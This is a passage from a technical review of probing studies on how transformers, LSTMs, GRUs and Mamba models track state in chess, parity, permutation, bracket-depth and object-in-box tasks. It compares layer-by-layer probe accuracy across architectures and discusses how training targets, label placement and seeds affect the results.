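Mamba's small advantage in Collet's games doesn't hold for recurrent models in general. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-2-style transformer and an LSTM on the same chess games, and the transformer did better at every data size. They trained the LSTM with and without occasional piece names in the transcripts. It was their only non-transformer architecture, since their two other alternatives, Reformer and Performer, are transformers that approximate full attention.

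The study used prompts that stop halfway through a move, rather than linear probes, and checked how the model continued. This was possible because the notation gives each move as two tokens, the start square and the end square. In one example, White's bishop is still on f1 and the prompt ends with "f1". The legal continuations are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. An answer of g1 would suggest that the model doesn't represent the piece as a bishop, and an answer of g2 would suggest that it doesn't represent the pawn there. This tests task accuracy, and a wrong answer could also come from a failure to learn the rules.

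The table shows how often the model's top choice was a legal end square for the piece that actually moved next. The 1,000 test positions came after 51 to 100 moves.

| Training games | Transformer | Transformer, attention limited to 50 tokens | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 69.5% | 60.2% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 86.0% | 73.8% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 95.8% | 93.4% |

Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that access to the whole game history helps with tracking the board. The limited-attention results support this, since that model differs from the full transformer only in how far back it can attend. The LSTM comparison is weaker evidence because the models also differ in size. The transformer had 85 million parameters and the LSTM had 24 or 32 million, although making the transformer larger hurt its accuracy on the smallest dataset.

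The LSTM's deficit shrank from 19.1 points with 50,000 games to 4.3 points with 200,000. Collet trained models on hundreds of times more games, so Mamba's lead there doesn't contradict the LSTM's deficit. A recurrent model may need more games to learn what to keep in memory, or Mamba may be better suited to chess than an LSTM. No experiment has distinguished between these explanations.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of game used for testing. Walker and Lyons trained models on up to 10 million human games, and their recurrent models clearly beat the transformer at the two smallest sizes. At the largest size, every main architecture predicted the complete state correctly for at least 99.95% of positions in human games, compared with 96.60–99.03% in random legal games of the same length. Replacing Mamba-3 with the older Mamba-2 lowered accuracy on these random games by 3 to 13 points, depending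 on model size, although the two versions did not have exactly the same number of parameters. A probe comparison that used only human games could therefore give two architectures similar scores even if one relies more on familiar positions.

### Halfway through "Nf3"

With one token per character, a researcher who probes every token of "Nf3" has to decide which board is correct at "N", "f" and "3". After 1.e4 e5, White's next move might unfold like this:

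| Character just read | What the rules and the board imply | Board to use as the label |
|---|---|---|
| . | White is about to move | the old board |
| N | one of White's knights will move | the old board, strictly speaking |
| f | the knight on g1 must be going to f3 | old or new |
| 3 | the knight is on f3 | the new board |

At "f", the move isn't complete, but f3 is the only square on that file that a white knight can reach. A model that tracks the board could already represent the knight on f3. If the probe's label is the old board, this would count as an error.

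Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem by reading the activations only at the full stop before each of White's moves. At that point the previous move is complete and it is always White's turn, so "mine" and "yours" keep the same meaning. They also note that linear probes find little board state at some characters, so much of the board is apparently not in the transformer's residual stream in a linear form there. Ambiguous labels can't be the main reason, because the old and new boards in the example differ only on g1 and f3. A perfect copy of either board would still match the other on 62 of 64 squares, or 97%.

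The transformer still needs some of the board partway through a move. After "N", for instance, the next character depends on where White's knights can go. The transformer can attend to the earlier full stop, where the board is readable, and retrieve only the information relevant to their moves.

Mamba's recurrent state, by contrast, has to carry the whole position through "N", "f" and "3", or at least enough information to work it out again. A probe on the recurrent state should therefore find the old board at "N", with g1 and f3 changing at "f" or "3" and the other squares staying the same. The residual stream might still show little of the board, since Mamba doesn't have to write its whole recurrent state there. Mamba might also update late, because each layer has access to its last few inputs and could process the whole move at the space after "Nf3".

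A limited search found no measurement of when, within a move, a recurrent model updates its board state. Collet's heatmaps have one column per move number, not per character, and the text doesn't specify which character the probes read. Both sets of weights are public, so a researcher could train separate probes for each point in a move and score changed squares separately from unchanged ones. An average over all 64 squares would hide the timing, since a model that updated one character late would lose only about three percentage points of accuracy at that character.

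## Parity, permutations and brackets: five architectures on identical data

In a single-author preprint, Jiang trained five architectures on identical data from three small formal tasks, rather than board games, and probed the residual stream of each in the same way. This is the most fully controlled layer comparison found in a limited search.

In the parity task, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and the label at each token is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, each token either swaps the first two of three objects or rotates all three, and the label is the current arrangement. The six possible arrangements, together with the rules for combining them, form the group $S_3$. As with the cups, the order of the moves matters. The example in the table starts from ABC. In the bracket task, the input is a balanced string of round and square brackets,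 and the label is the nesting depth, from 0 to 10.

| Task | Example input | Label after each token |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 | even, odd, even, even, odd |
| Permutation | swap, rotate, rotate, swap | BAC, CBA, ACB, CAB |
| Bracket depth | `( [ ] [ ( ) ] )` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 |

Each task had 50,000 training sequences of 40 tokens. Every model had four layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers, and Jiang trained each one from four random seeds. The transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 had about 830,000 parameters each. The LSTM had 530,000 and the GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, had 398,000. Jiang also ran larger versions of the LSTM and GRU as controls.

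The models learned to output the label after every token, as in Walker and Lyons's chess study, so the results can't show whether next-token prediction would produce the same representations. This training also makes the probe score after the last layer uninformative, so the scores from earlier layers are the ones of interest. The model's output step is roughly a linear classifier on the last layer's vector, and a linear probe there should therefore do about as well as the model.

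### The layer profiles

The table gives chance-normalised probe accuracy, averaged over four runs.

| Task | Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | LSTM | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.203 | 1.000 |
| | GRU | 0.428 | 0.516 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| | Mamba | 0.107 | 0.211 | 0.454 | 0.997 |
| | Mamba-2 | 0.114 | 0.229 | 0.431 | 0.999 |
| | Transformer | 0.106 | 0.394 | 0.659 | 0.999 |
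| Permutation | LSTM | 0.139 | 0.192 | 0.263 | 1.000 |
| | GRU | 0.243 | 0.308 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| | Mamba | 0.166 | 0.303 | 0.555 | 0.996 |
| | Mamba-2 | 0.178 | 0.275 | 0.442 | 0.948 |
| | Transformer | 0.181 | 0.285 | 0.455 | 0.913 |
| Bracket depth | LSTM | 0.732 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | GRU | 0.942 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Mamba | 0.811 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Mamba-2 | 0.829 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
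| | Transformer | 0.993 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The layer at which probes can recover the state depends more on the task than on the architecture. Probes recover bracket depth almost perfectly from every model by the second layer, but they don't fully recover parity and permutations until the fourth.

The transformer's state is readable at an earlier layer than the LSTM's or Mamba's on both parity and brackets. On parity, the transformer's score climbs gradually, while the LSTM's jumps at the last layer. On brackets, the transformer's score is high immediately, and the LSTM's catches up one layer later. Jiang originally described these results as a reversal between tasks, but the only thing that reverses is which model's score rises abruptly.

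Permutations fit this description less well because the transformer no longer leads the state-space models. At the third layer, it scores 0.455, about the same as Mamba-2 and below Mamba. Jiang groups permutations with parity because the state becomes readable late, which is true of all five architectures.

### Why depth is easy to read early

Depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets so far, so a model can compute it without following the brackets one by one. For example, the five tokens `( [ ] [ (` include four opening brackets and one closing bracket. If each opening bracket counts as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, the average is 0.6, and multiplying it by the position, 5, gives the depth, 3.

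A transformer layer can do this by spreading its attention evenly over the sequence and using its position input to turn the average into a count. Jiang's four first-layer heads came close to that. Their attention patterns were almost identical, spread over the whole prefix with a slight preference for recent tokens, and none specialised in unclosed brackets.

Once the count is in the residual stream, a linear probe can divide its range into 11 intervals, one for each depth, but it can't recover parity from the count unless the model first applies another nonlinear step. This is one reason to expect parity to appear later in any architecture.

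Mamba could also count in one layer by keeping its memory factors close to 1 and adding or subtracting a fixed amount at each bracket, so its lower first-layer score isn't due to a limit of the architecture. Part of the gap to the transformer comes from the probe, since a small nonlinear probe scored about 6 percentage points higher on that layer, roughly a third of the gap.

The intermediate parity scores are harder to interpret because they average over 40 positions. The LSTM's 0.203 at the third layer could mean that parity is weakly decodable at every position, but a probe that was perfect on the first eight tokens and guessed on the other 32 would score about the same. A low score on permutations can also mean that the model has determined part of the answer. When the transformers of Li and colleagues had worked out only whether the permutation was odd or even, the probe gave the correct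 arrangement a probability of about one third, which corresponds to a chance-normalised score of 0.20.

### Carrying a state without showing it

The LSTM updates its memory at every token, but probes can read little parity from it until the last layer. This is because updating at every token doesn't require every layer to hold the parity. Suppose that the first three layers of an LSTM stack pass along the current digit and the fourth keeps the running parity. For the input 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the fourth layer's memory goes through even, odd, even, even, odd, updating as each digit arrives. A probe on the stream after the third layer finds only the digits, because the parity is held in the fourth layer's memory and isn't in the stream until that layer writes to it.

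Training puts little pressure on the lower layers to compute parity. A single LSTM layer can compute it, and the output depends only on the final vector, so any of the four layers can do so as long as the result reaches that vector. Incremental tracking is therefore compatible with either an early or a late layer profile.

Wang and Reid found signs that pretrained Mamba models also hold information in the recurrent state that is harder to read from the residual stream. Their method ranks words by an activation's average effect on the model's later output. They looked for intermediate concepts, such as the result of the first step in a two-step sum. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, they recovered these concepts better from the recurrent state than from the residual stream on all six kinds of task. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how highly the method ranks the concept, not probe or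 task accuracy. The largest gap was on typo correction, where the state scored 0.706 and the stream 0.303, followed by order of operations in arithmetic, with 0.795 and 0.460.

Probing the recurrent state in Jiang's models would test the explanation directly. This would be simplest for the LSTM, whose memory is only two vectors of 128 numbers each. It would be harder for Mamba, whose raw states were almost identical from one input to the next in *Lost in State Space*.

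The parity that the probe finds after Mamba's fourth layer is probably the output of a method that works only up to a certain length, whereas the LSTM could be keeping a true running parity. Jiang's Mamba lost accuracy on longer sequences, though it still did better than chance. In *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025), a two-layer Mamba reached 100% task accuracy on its training data but about 50%, which is chance, on longer sequences. The paper also proves that mixing in layers of S4D, an older state-space design with a fixed update rule, doesn't overcome Mamba's inability to solve parity at every length with finite precision.

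### Differences between training runs

On parity, the transformer's third-layer score varies widely across the four seeds, from 0.266 to 0.951, with a standard deviation of 0.288. One transformer had therefore nearly finished computing parity by the third layer, while another scored close to the LSTM. The transformer's mean score exceeds Mamba's, 0.659 to 0.454, by less than one and a half standard errors. Its lead over the LSTM is about three standard errors, since the LSTM runs barely differed from one another.

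The bracket result is steadier. The transformer's first-layer score varied by only 0.004, compared with 0.093 for Mamba and 0.066 for the LSTM.

The GRU is the clearest exception to any simple rule about recurrent models. On parity, one run scored 1.0 after the first layer and the other three scored between 0.21 and 0.25, giving a mean of 0.428. The first run shows that a single recurrent layer can compute parity and write it to the stream. At the third layer, the mean of 0.819 and standard deviation of 0.362 are what three runs near 1 and one near 0.28 would produce. The four GRUs therefore seem to compute parity at three different depths, despite being trained on the same data.

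The GRU also had the highest third-layer score on permutations, well above the transformer's. The LSTM and the GRU are both gated recurrent networks with nonlinear updates, so the difference between them is hard to attribute to recurrence itself. Jiang suggests that the details of the gates matter more, but with four seeds, some of the difference may be due to chance.

### Training for depth or for content

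Jiang's most informative experiment reuses the bracket strings and changes only what the models learn to output, adding a second possible target. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) defines the stack top as the most recent bracket that is still open. In `( [ ] [ ( ) ] )`, the stack top after the third token is the round bracket, because the square one has just closed.

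One group of models learned to output the type of the stack top ("stack content" in Jiang's terms), and another learned to output the stack's depth, or size. Jiang then probed both groups for the stack top, using only positions where a closing bracket had just exposed an item opened at least eight tokens earlier, so the answer was never among the last few tokens.

A probe could still cheat by counting symbols. If a string has more unclosed round brackets than square ones, then the stack top is more likely to be round, and a classifier given only the number of each symbol was right 75.5% of the time. Jiang therefore built a test set in which these counts can't help. A miniature pair shows how it works:

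`( [ ( ) [ ] ( [ ] )`

`[ ( ( ) [ ] ( [ ] )`

The two strings have the same symbol counts, the same last four tokens and the same depth, but the top of the stack is a square bracket in the first and a round bracket in the second. A classifier that uses only counts or the last four tokens must give both strings the same answer, so it gets one right and one wrong. On the full matched set, such classifiers score exactly 50%, and a higher score requires some information about order.

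The next table gives probe accuracy for the stack top on that set, where chance is 0.5. The depth target has 11 classes and the stack top has two, so Jiang also trained models on a two-class version of depth.

| Trained to output | Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack top | Transformer | 0.530 | 0.728 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| Stack top | Mamba | 0.573 | 0.630 | 0.804 | 1.000 |
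| Exact depth | Transformer | 0.498 | 0.545 | 0.543 | 0.542 |
| Exact depth | Mamba | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| Two-class depth | Transformer | 0.500 | 0.547 | 0.560 | 0.572 |
| Two-class depth | Mamba | 0.535 | 0.529 | 0.548 | 0.525 |

The third layer is the fairest place to compare the models, since the training target largely determines what the fourth represents. In both architectures, probes could read the top of the stack from the third layer of models trained on content. They recovered almost nothing about it from models trained on depth, even though those models had processed the same brackets. A nonlinear probe didn't recover more, so the information doesn't seem to be present in a slightly more complicated form.

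This is useful evidence about state that the output doesn't need. A model trained to predict depth never needs the type of an open bracket, at this token or any later one, and the type wasn't readable from either architecture. Mamba in particular gains nothing from storing bracket types in its limited memory if a count is enough. In Othello, by contrast, a disc that is irrelevant now may decide a capture ten moves later, so training on those later predictions rewards keeping track of it.

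The training target also limits what anyone can infer from a missing state. A probe for the full contents of the stack would fail on these models because they were trained to predict depth, so the failure wouldn't show that the architecture can't keep a stack.

The contrast did not reproduce when Jiang repeated the experiment with 1.4-billion-parameter models, and Jiang restricts the claim to the four-layer ones.

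### Which tokens have labels, and how many

The content-trained models above were trained with labels only at query positions. Jiang tried a related target, the closing bracket that would be valid next, which gives the same information but has a label wherever a bracket is open. With these extra labels, probe accuracy for the stack top rose from 0.728 to 0.989 at the transformer's second layer, but only from 0.804 to 0.855 at Mamba's third layer.

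Before running the experiment, Jiang wrote down the hypothesis that the number of labels caused the improvement. To test it, Jiang kept labels on a random share of positions and removed the rest.

| Share of labels kept | 2% | 5% | 10% | 21.5% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, layer 2 | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.963 | 0.961 | 0.963 | 0.988 |
| Mamba, layer 3 | 0.667 | 0.710 | 0.760 | 0.806 | 0.835 | 0.843 |

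The number of labels made almost no difference to the transformer. With labels on a random 2% of positions, its second layer scored 0.983, far above the 0.728 it reached with many more labels placed only on query positions. Jiang concludes that it matters which positions are labeled, not how many, and notes that this explanation came after the results and needs its own test.

The conclusion seems reasonable for the transformer. Random positions include easy cases, such as an opening bracket, which is itself the top of the stack. These may help the network learn a two-step method in which the first layer computes the depth at every token and the second attends to the latest opening bracket at the current depth. Two layers are enough for this kind of task. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer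 matched brackets at least ten tokens apart with 98.2–100% task accuracy, on strings with 20 types of bracket.

By contrast, Mamba's score rose steadily with the number of labels. It was almost the same with query-only labels (0.804) as with a random 21.5% of all labels (0.806). If query positions made up a similar share of the data, there is no sign that label placement affected Mamba's score.

Labels along the way may help Mamba learn what to keep, since it has to carry the stack through every intervening token, while the transformer can look back. But Mamba's sensitivity to these labels may come from its update rule and not from recurrence in general. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) trained models by next-token prediction on Python sessions that shuffle variables and only occasionally print part of the result. DeltaNet with the wider range of factors tracked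 the variables well despite this sparse supervision, while transformers failed to generalise. These results measure task performance on a different problem, and the paper did not probe the stream.

These experiments don't show whether the stack top was readable between queries, because the probes always read query positions, although the labels varied. Testing this would require probing the unlabelled tokens of a model trained only on queries. If Mamba were tracking the stack incrementally, the stack top should be recoverable at those tokens from its recurrent state, though perhaps not from its residual stream. If the transformer deferred the computation, its residual stream should contain little information about the stack top until the query.

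Jiang also tested whether a coarse training target would erase finer distinctions. Using four types of bracket, one group of models was trained to predict the exact type of the bracket on top of the stack, and another only which of two classes it belonged to. Jiang predicted that probes for the exact type would score no more than 0.30 on the second group, where chance is 0.251. They scored 0.591 in the transformer and 0.506 in Mamba, and Jiang concludes that much of the fine distinction survives.

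That conclusion looks too strong for Mamba. If the four types are equally common, a probe that recovers only the coarse class will be right half the time by guessing a type from that class. Mamba's 0.506 is almost exactly that score. The threshold of 0.30 was too low to test the hypothesis, and only the transformer's result suggests that some fine detail remained.

### Larger models

Jiang repeated the main tasks with two pretrained language models, Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, fine-tuning each model on each task with four seeds. The layer-by-layer profiles broadly resembled those of the small models. On parity, Mamba's probe score stayed low until late in its 24 layers, while Pythia's rose gradually over its 12. On brackets, probes could read the bracket depth within the first few layers of Pythia, but their scores rose more slowly in Mamba. After the last layer, probes on both models scored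 97–99% on parity and bracket depth.

The permutation task doesn't allow a fair comparison at this scale. The probes reached only 63.0% in Pythia and 78.7% in Mamba after the final layer, which suggests that neither model had learned the task properly.

Jiang also probed the two models for bracket depth in real Python functions. Pythia came within one percentage point of its best accuracy 55% of the way through its layers (roughly layer 7 of 12), and Mamba did so 83% of the way through (roughly layer 20 of 24). Most code is only shallowly nested, so a probe can score well by predicting small depths. In the later version of the preprint, accuracy after the first layer was already 85.9% for Pythia and 81.6% for Mamba, compared with 74.4% and 60.8% in the first version. Between versions, Jiang corrected which vectors the analysis used, which may explain the higher accuracies and smaller gap.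 The order of the two models stayed the same.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so these profiles partly reflect training on the labels. The frozen 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Pythia and Mamba are better evidence of what next-token prediction produces, because Jiang gave them the tasks as text and trained only the probes. Probes for bracket depth reached similar peak accuracy in both models, 73.2% in Pythia and 76.4% in Mamba, but the peak came an eighth of the way through Pythia's layers and halfway through Mamba's. Probes for the top of the stack peaked at 85.9% in Pythia and 84.4% in Mamba, again earlier in Pythia.

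Scores on parity and permutations stayed close to chance in both frozen models, so they can't show whether the late profile on those tasks exists without training on the labels. This part of the study also used only two seeds. It had no untrained networks as a baseline, so some of Pythia's early depth score may not come from training.

### Predictions that failed

The preprint's first version took its title from the reversal of profiles between tasks. It proposed dividing tasks into those where each token updates a running state, as in parity and permutations, and those where the state is a stack of brackets. The later version keeps the reversal only as a motivating observation.

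The evidence for the two families was decent, at least in Mamba. Jiang gave each profile a single chance-corrected score, which is higher when the state becomes readable at earlier layers. Jiang then compared the scores for running totals with those for stack contents that had the same number of classes.

| Classes | Running total | Stack content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.326 | 0.689 |
| 3 | 0.236 | 0.696 |
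| 4 | 0.242 | 0.717 |

All of these models had task accuracy above 99%, so neither the number of classes nor poor learning explains the gap. Jiang then used the families to predict the scores for three new tasks, fixing the thresholds before training.

| New task | Prediction | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying in base-4 addition | below 0.50 | 0.941 | 0.996 |
| Three counters modulo 3 | below 0.50 | 0.517 | 0.371 |
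| The item just below the stack top | above 0.60 | 0.654 | 0.585 |

A prediction counted as correct only if it held for both architectures, and none of the three did. Two were each correct for one architecture and off by less than 0.02 for the other. The prediction for the carrying task was far off. A probe that saw only the current column already scored 0.876 on that task, even though carrying seems to require a running state, since a carry can pass through many columns. Most carries depend on the digits in the current column, so the state is easy to read early whatever family the task belongs to, and Jiang dropped the classification.

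Another pattern held in four-layer hybrids of attention and state-space blocks but not in six-layer ones. In the four-layer hybrids, the probe score after the third layer depended on the type of the last block, with group averages of 0.9995 and 0.647. The gap appeared again with four new seeds and every possible mixed arrangement. In the six-layer hybrids, Jiang probed after the fourth layer, and neither the type of the last block nor the type of the block just above the probe predicted the score.

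## Entity tracking in text: state at every sentence or only at the question

Text about objects in boxes tests incremental tracking better than Othello, where the model must use the board state to predict every move. Nearly every sentence changes the contents of some box, but the model needs those contents only when a question names the box. If a probe can decode the contents of every box before the question, the model has computed more than it needed to predict the next token.

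Predictions within ordinary sentences can also draw on the state, but they usually depend on one object, not on the whole collection.

### One passage, two predictions

Here is a short passage in the format that Tang and colleagues use, where each object comes before its box:

*The coin is in Box 0, the spoon is in Box 1. Put the watch into Box 1. Move the coin in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the*

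The table shows what a probe should be able to read at different points in the text, first for a model that updates the state of the boxes at every sentence and then for one that works it out only at the question. Neither prediction changes between the listed points.

| Text just read | Incremental tracking | Deferred computation |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is in Box 0, | coin in 0 | coin in 0 |
| the spoon is in Box 1. | coin in 0; spoon in 1 | spoon in 1 |
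| Put the watch | same as before | the watch is new |
| into Box 1. | coin in 0; spoon and watch in 1 | watch goes into 1 |
| Move the coin | same as before | the coin is about to move |
| in Box 0 | 0 empty; spoon and watch in 1 | coin leaves 0 |
| to Box 1. | 0 empty; spoon, watch and coin in 1 | coin goes into 1 |
| Box | same as before | nothing about either box |
| 1 | same as before | the question concerns 1 |
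| contains the | same as before | spoon, watch and coin in 1 |

The predictions differ most just before the question. At that point an incremental model has already computed the contents of both boxes, while a deferring model has recorded only the latest change. For Mamba, the middle column describes the recurrent state. The residual stream could look like the right-hand column even if the model tracks every box.

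### Probes for every box and probes for one

Tang and colleagues studied three pretrained transformers, Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, and ran the state probes on the two larger ones. Their passages had seven boxes, up to three objects in a box and up to 12 changes. The objects came from a list of 100.

They trained one global probe for each of the 100 objects to predict which of the seven boxes held the object, with an eighth class for objects in no box. They also trained 100 local probes to predict whether an object was in the box named in the question, and 100 mention probes to predict whether the text had mentioned the object. The input to every probe was the residual stream at the final "the", the last token before the answer, and each layer had its own set of probes.

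Most of the 100 objects are absent from any one passage, so the main scores cover only objects the passage mentions. In CodeLlama, the global probes stayed below 30% at every layer, compared with about 12% for random guessing. That is a chance-normalised accuracy of at most 0.20. The local probes reached almost 90%. The mention probes also did well, so the final vector contains information about which objects were mentioned, but doesn't organise it by box. Llama showed the same pattern.

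By the final "the", the model has already read which box the question is about, and it could have discarded information about the other boxes a few tokens earlier. Tang and colleagues therefore also tried the other tokens of the question and the full stop before it, but none gave better results than "the".

The local probes score almost 90%, but if a box holds one of ten mentioned objects, a probe that always answers "not in this box" is also right 90% of the time. Recall (the share of objects in the box that the probe finds) and precision (the share of its positive answers that are correct) are more informative. The table gives both for CodeLlama, with probes for the contents of the box the text has just named.

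| Token that the probe reads | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in each change | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

Accuracy is almost the same in the first and last rows, but the probe at "the" identifies the box's contents far better. This is the study's clearest sign that the model assembles the contents of a box only once the question requires them.

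A model could also apply the changes to the box only after the question, one at a time in successive layers. Probes for the box's earlier contents would then be most accurate at shallower layers than probes for its final contents. Tang and colleagues found no such order in either model, even though they analyzed only passages for which the model answered correctly. Each model seems to combine the changes at roughly one depth.

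The small amount of training data weakens the negative result for global state. The state probes were trained on about 5,000 prompts. If a prompt mentions about ten of the 100 objects, each object appears in roughly 500 prompts, or about 60 for each of the eight possible answers. The vectors in a 13-billion-parameter model have thousands of entries, so a probe trained on so few examples could easily miss information that is there. The mention probes worked with the same data, but their yes-or-no task was easier. Probes that share weights across objects would need fewer examples of each object.

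The models were also not very good at the task in this format. Without worked examples in the prompt, CodeLlama gave the exact contents of a non-empty box only 12.6% of the time after one change to that box, and 28.5% after two. Its first answer alone was correct in 91% of passages with a single addition and 84% of those with a single removal. Llama gave the exact contents 28.8% of the time after one change and 56.3% after two. With two worked examples, those figures rose to 91.3% and 73.7%. The state probes used prompts without examples, so probing Llama with examples in the prompt would be a better test of how a transformer does the task when it does it well.

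### Could the state be spread over earlier tokens?

A transformer could store the contents of each box at the latest mention of that box, because later tokens can attend to every earlier one. Together these positions would hold a complete and current record, but a probe on the final token wouldn't find it. The global probe results are therefore evidence against a copy of the whole state in one vector, but they don't rule out a state spread over many positions.

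The first row of the table above is the most direct check on this possibility. At the box number in each change, the probes did badly at identifying everything in that box at that point. Llama did somewhat better than CodeLlama, with 51% recall, but its precision was only 15%.

However, these probes read only the last layer, which Tang and colleagues chose because the probes on "the" did best near the end of the network. The last layer is a poor place to look for stored information because later tokens have no access to its output in a transformer. Anything the model stores for a later question must already be present in an earlier layer, and the last layer may replace it with information about the next word. Repeating the test at the middle layers would resolve much of this uncertainty.

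Another set of 700 probes reveals more about what earlier tokens hold. Tang and colleagues trained one probe for each pairing of an object with a box, to classify the pair as absent, present or removed. At the object and the box number in each sentence, the probes were accurate about the pair in that sentence from the early layers on. They then changed the labels so that the probes had to read the status of every pair so far from each box number. Accuracy on the mentioned pairs fell to about one third, which is chance. The model seems to encode each change separately at the tokens that describe it, without combining the changes at any token.

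The trail is enough to answer many questions. By swapping activations between passages, Tang and colleagues traced how CodeLlama retrieves an object that an earlier sentence put into a box:

1. At the earlier mention of the box, attention heads in the early layers record where the object comes in the order of objects.
2. At the box number in the question, heads in the middle layers look back to that earlier mention and copy the position.
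3. At "the", middle-layer heads collect the position from the box number.
4. Later heads use it to find the object and raise its probability.

The model therefore links each object to its box when it reads the sentence, but combines the links only at the question.

This method can fail when an object is removed from a box. The models appeared to mark the object as removed everywhere, whereas a model that kept separate contents for each box would remove it from only that box. Suppose Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill, the pill in Box 0 is removed, and the question is about Box 3. CodeLlama wrongly left the pill out of its answer in 56% of such cases, and Llama did so in 27%.

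When a text removed an object and later put it back, CodeLlama still left the object out 62% of the time, but Llama did so only 1% of the time. Llama must therefore take some account of the order of changes. It could do this without a running state, by giving more weight to the latest mention of the object, but a larger transformer does use more than the crude removal mark.

### Earlier studies that found the state

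Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) had reported a seemingly opposite result in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They probed BART and T5, two pretrained transformers, after fine-tuning them to continue two kinds of text. The Alchemy texts are people's instructions for pouring, draining and mixing beakers of coloured liquid. The TextWorld texts come from simple adventure games in which a player picks things up and opens containers.

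On Alchemy, the probes on T5 got every fact about a beaker right for 75.5% of beakers, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed since the start and 64.9% for probes on an untrained network. On TextWorld, the probes on T5 reached 96.9%, compared with 81.8% for a baseline that didn't use a language model. On a scale where the best baseline is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, the scores are about 0.30 for Alchemy and 0.83 for TextWorld. The probes recovered the complete state much less often, in 14.3% of Alchemy texts and 53.8% of TextWorld ones.

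These results are good evidence that the models represent changes the text never spells out, especially in TextWorld. They are weaker evidence of when a model computes those changes. BART and T5 have encoders in which every token can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. For Alchemy, the probe took the encoder's representation of a beaker's opening description, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", and recovered the beaker's contents after all the instructions. CodeLlama couldn't store the final contents there, because it processes the opening description without access to the instructions that follow.

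The encoder also starts from scratch whenever the text gets longer, so Li, Nye and Andreas showed that it can work out much of the state after any given instruction, but not that it carries a state from one instruction to the next. BART and T5 had to produce the next instruction, which could involve any beaker, whereas only Box 1 matters after "Box 1 contains the". The end of every Alchemy text was therefore, in effect, a query position for all the beakers.

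The permutation experiments by Li, Guo and Andreas also differ from the box task, because their transformers were trained to give the current arrangement after each shuffle. Every token was a query position, so the models could not put off computing the arrangement until a later question.

Li, Guo and Andreas identify two mechanisms. The first, which they call the associative algorithm, joins shuffles into longer and longer stretches, as in the example with three cups. The second, the parity-associative algorithm, also uses the odd-or-even shortcut, which relies on early attention heads that identify shuffles made of an odd number of swaps.

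A linear probe can decode parity well before the last layer in parity-associative models, but only at the last layer or not at all in associative models. Both kinds of model learn the task, and the order of the training data alone can determine which algorithm a network learns. The GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they were not. Because two transformers can differ this much, a difference in layer profiles between a single Mamba and a single transformer is weak evidence of a difference between architectures.

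Neither this study nor Tang and colleagues found a transformer that applied changes one at a time, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. The results are consistent if transformers combine changes in parallel, at whichever tokens training requires an answer. A permutation model would then have the current arrangement at every token because it must output the arrangement there, while a pretrained model reading a story about boxes mostly would not.

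### Naming the object makes deferral easier

Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference also arises because their texts always name the object that moves. Shuffles don't, so a model can't track an object just by looking back to its latest mention.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) turns this distinction into four levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, a variable gets one value and keeps it. At the second, a new value can replace the old one. The third level includes updates that depend on old values, and the fourth covers finite-state tracking in general. Sentences that name an object's new box resemble the second level. Shuffling three objects belongs to the third level, and shuffling five belongs to the fourth. None of the pretrained models tested, including hybrids of recurrent layers and attention, reliably solved the third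 level. The benchmark measures only task performance and does not include probes.

The difference also shows up in plain English. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested models on a story in which three people repeatedly swap the items they hold, told in sentences that name the people but not the items. Llama 3 70B, answering directly after one worked example, was right every time after one swap, 58% of the time after two and 38% after three. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time. In the box task, the similar Llama 3.1 70B gave the exact contents 72% of the time after three changes. The comparison is rough because the prompts and scoring differ, but the gap is in the expected direction.

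Such failures don't seem to be inevitable at these lengths. On a related task where people swap places in a line, Rezaee and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at or above 96% through ten swaps, without writing out its reasoning. Nobody has probed GPT-4o on these stories, so it isn't known whether the model waits until the question to work out the state.

### The same program traces for three models

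It is still unknown whether a recurrent model would keep the contents of every box readable. A limited search of preprints found no study that probed Mamba or an LSTM sentence by sentence on the same entity text as a transformer. The closest experiment compares architectures on short computer programs and measures task accuracy instead of probing the state.

The Python sessions in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* shuffle variables and occasionally print part of the result, as in this miniature version:

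```
a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
a, b = b, a
b, c = c, b
print(b)
3
```

After the first swap, the values of a, b and c are 2, 1 and 3. After the second they are 2, 3 and 1, so the correct output is 3. The model needs the state only when it predicts a printed value. Between prints it has to carry the state forward or be able to reconstruct it, much as with the boxes between questions.

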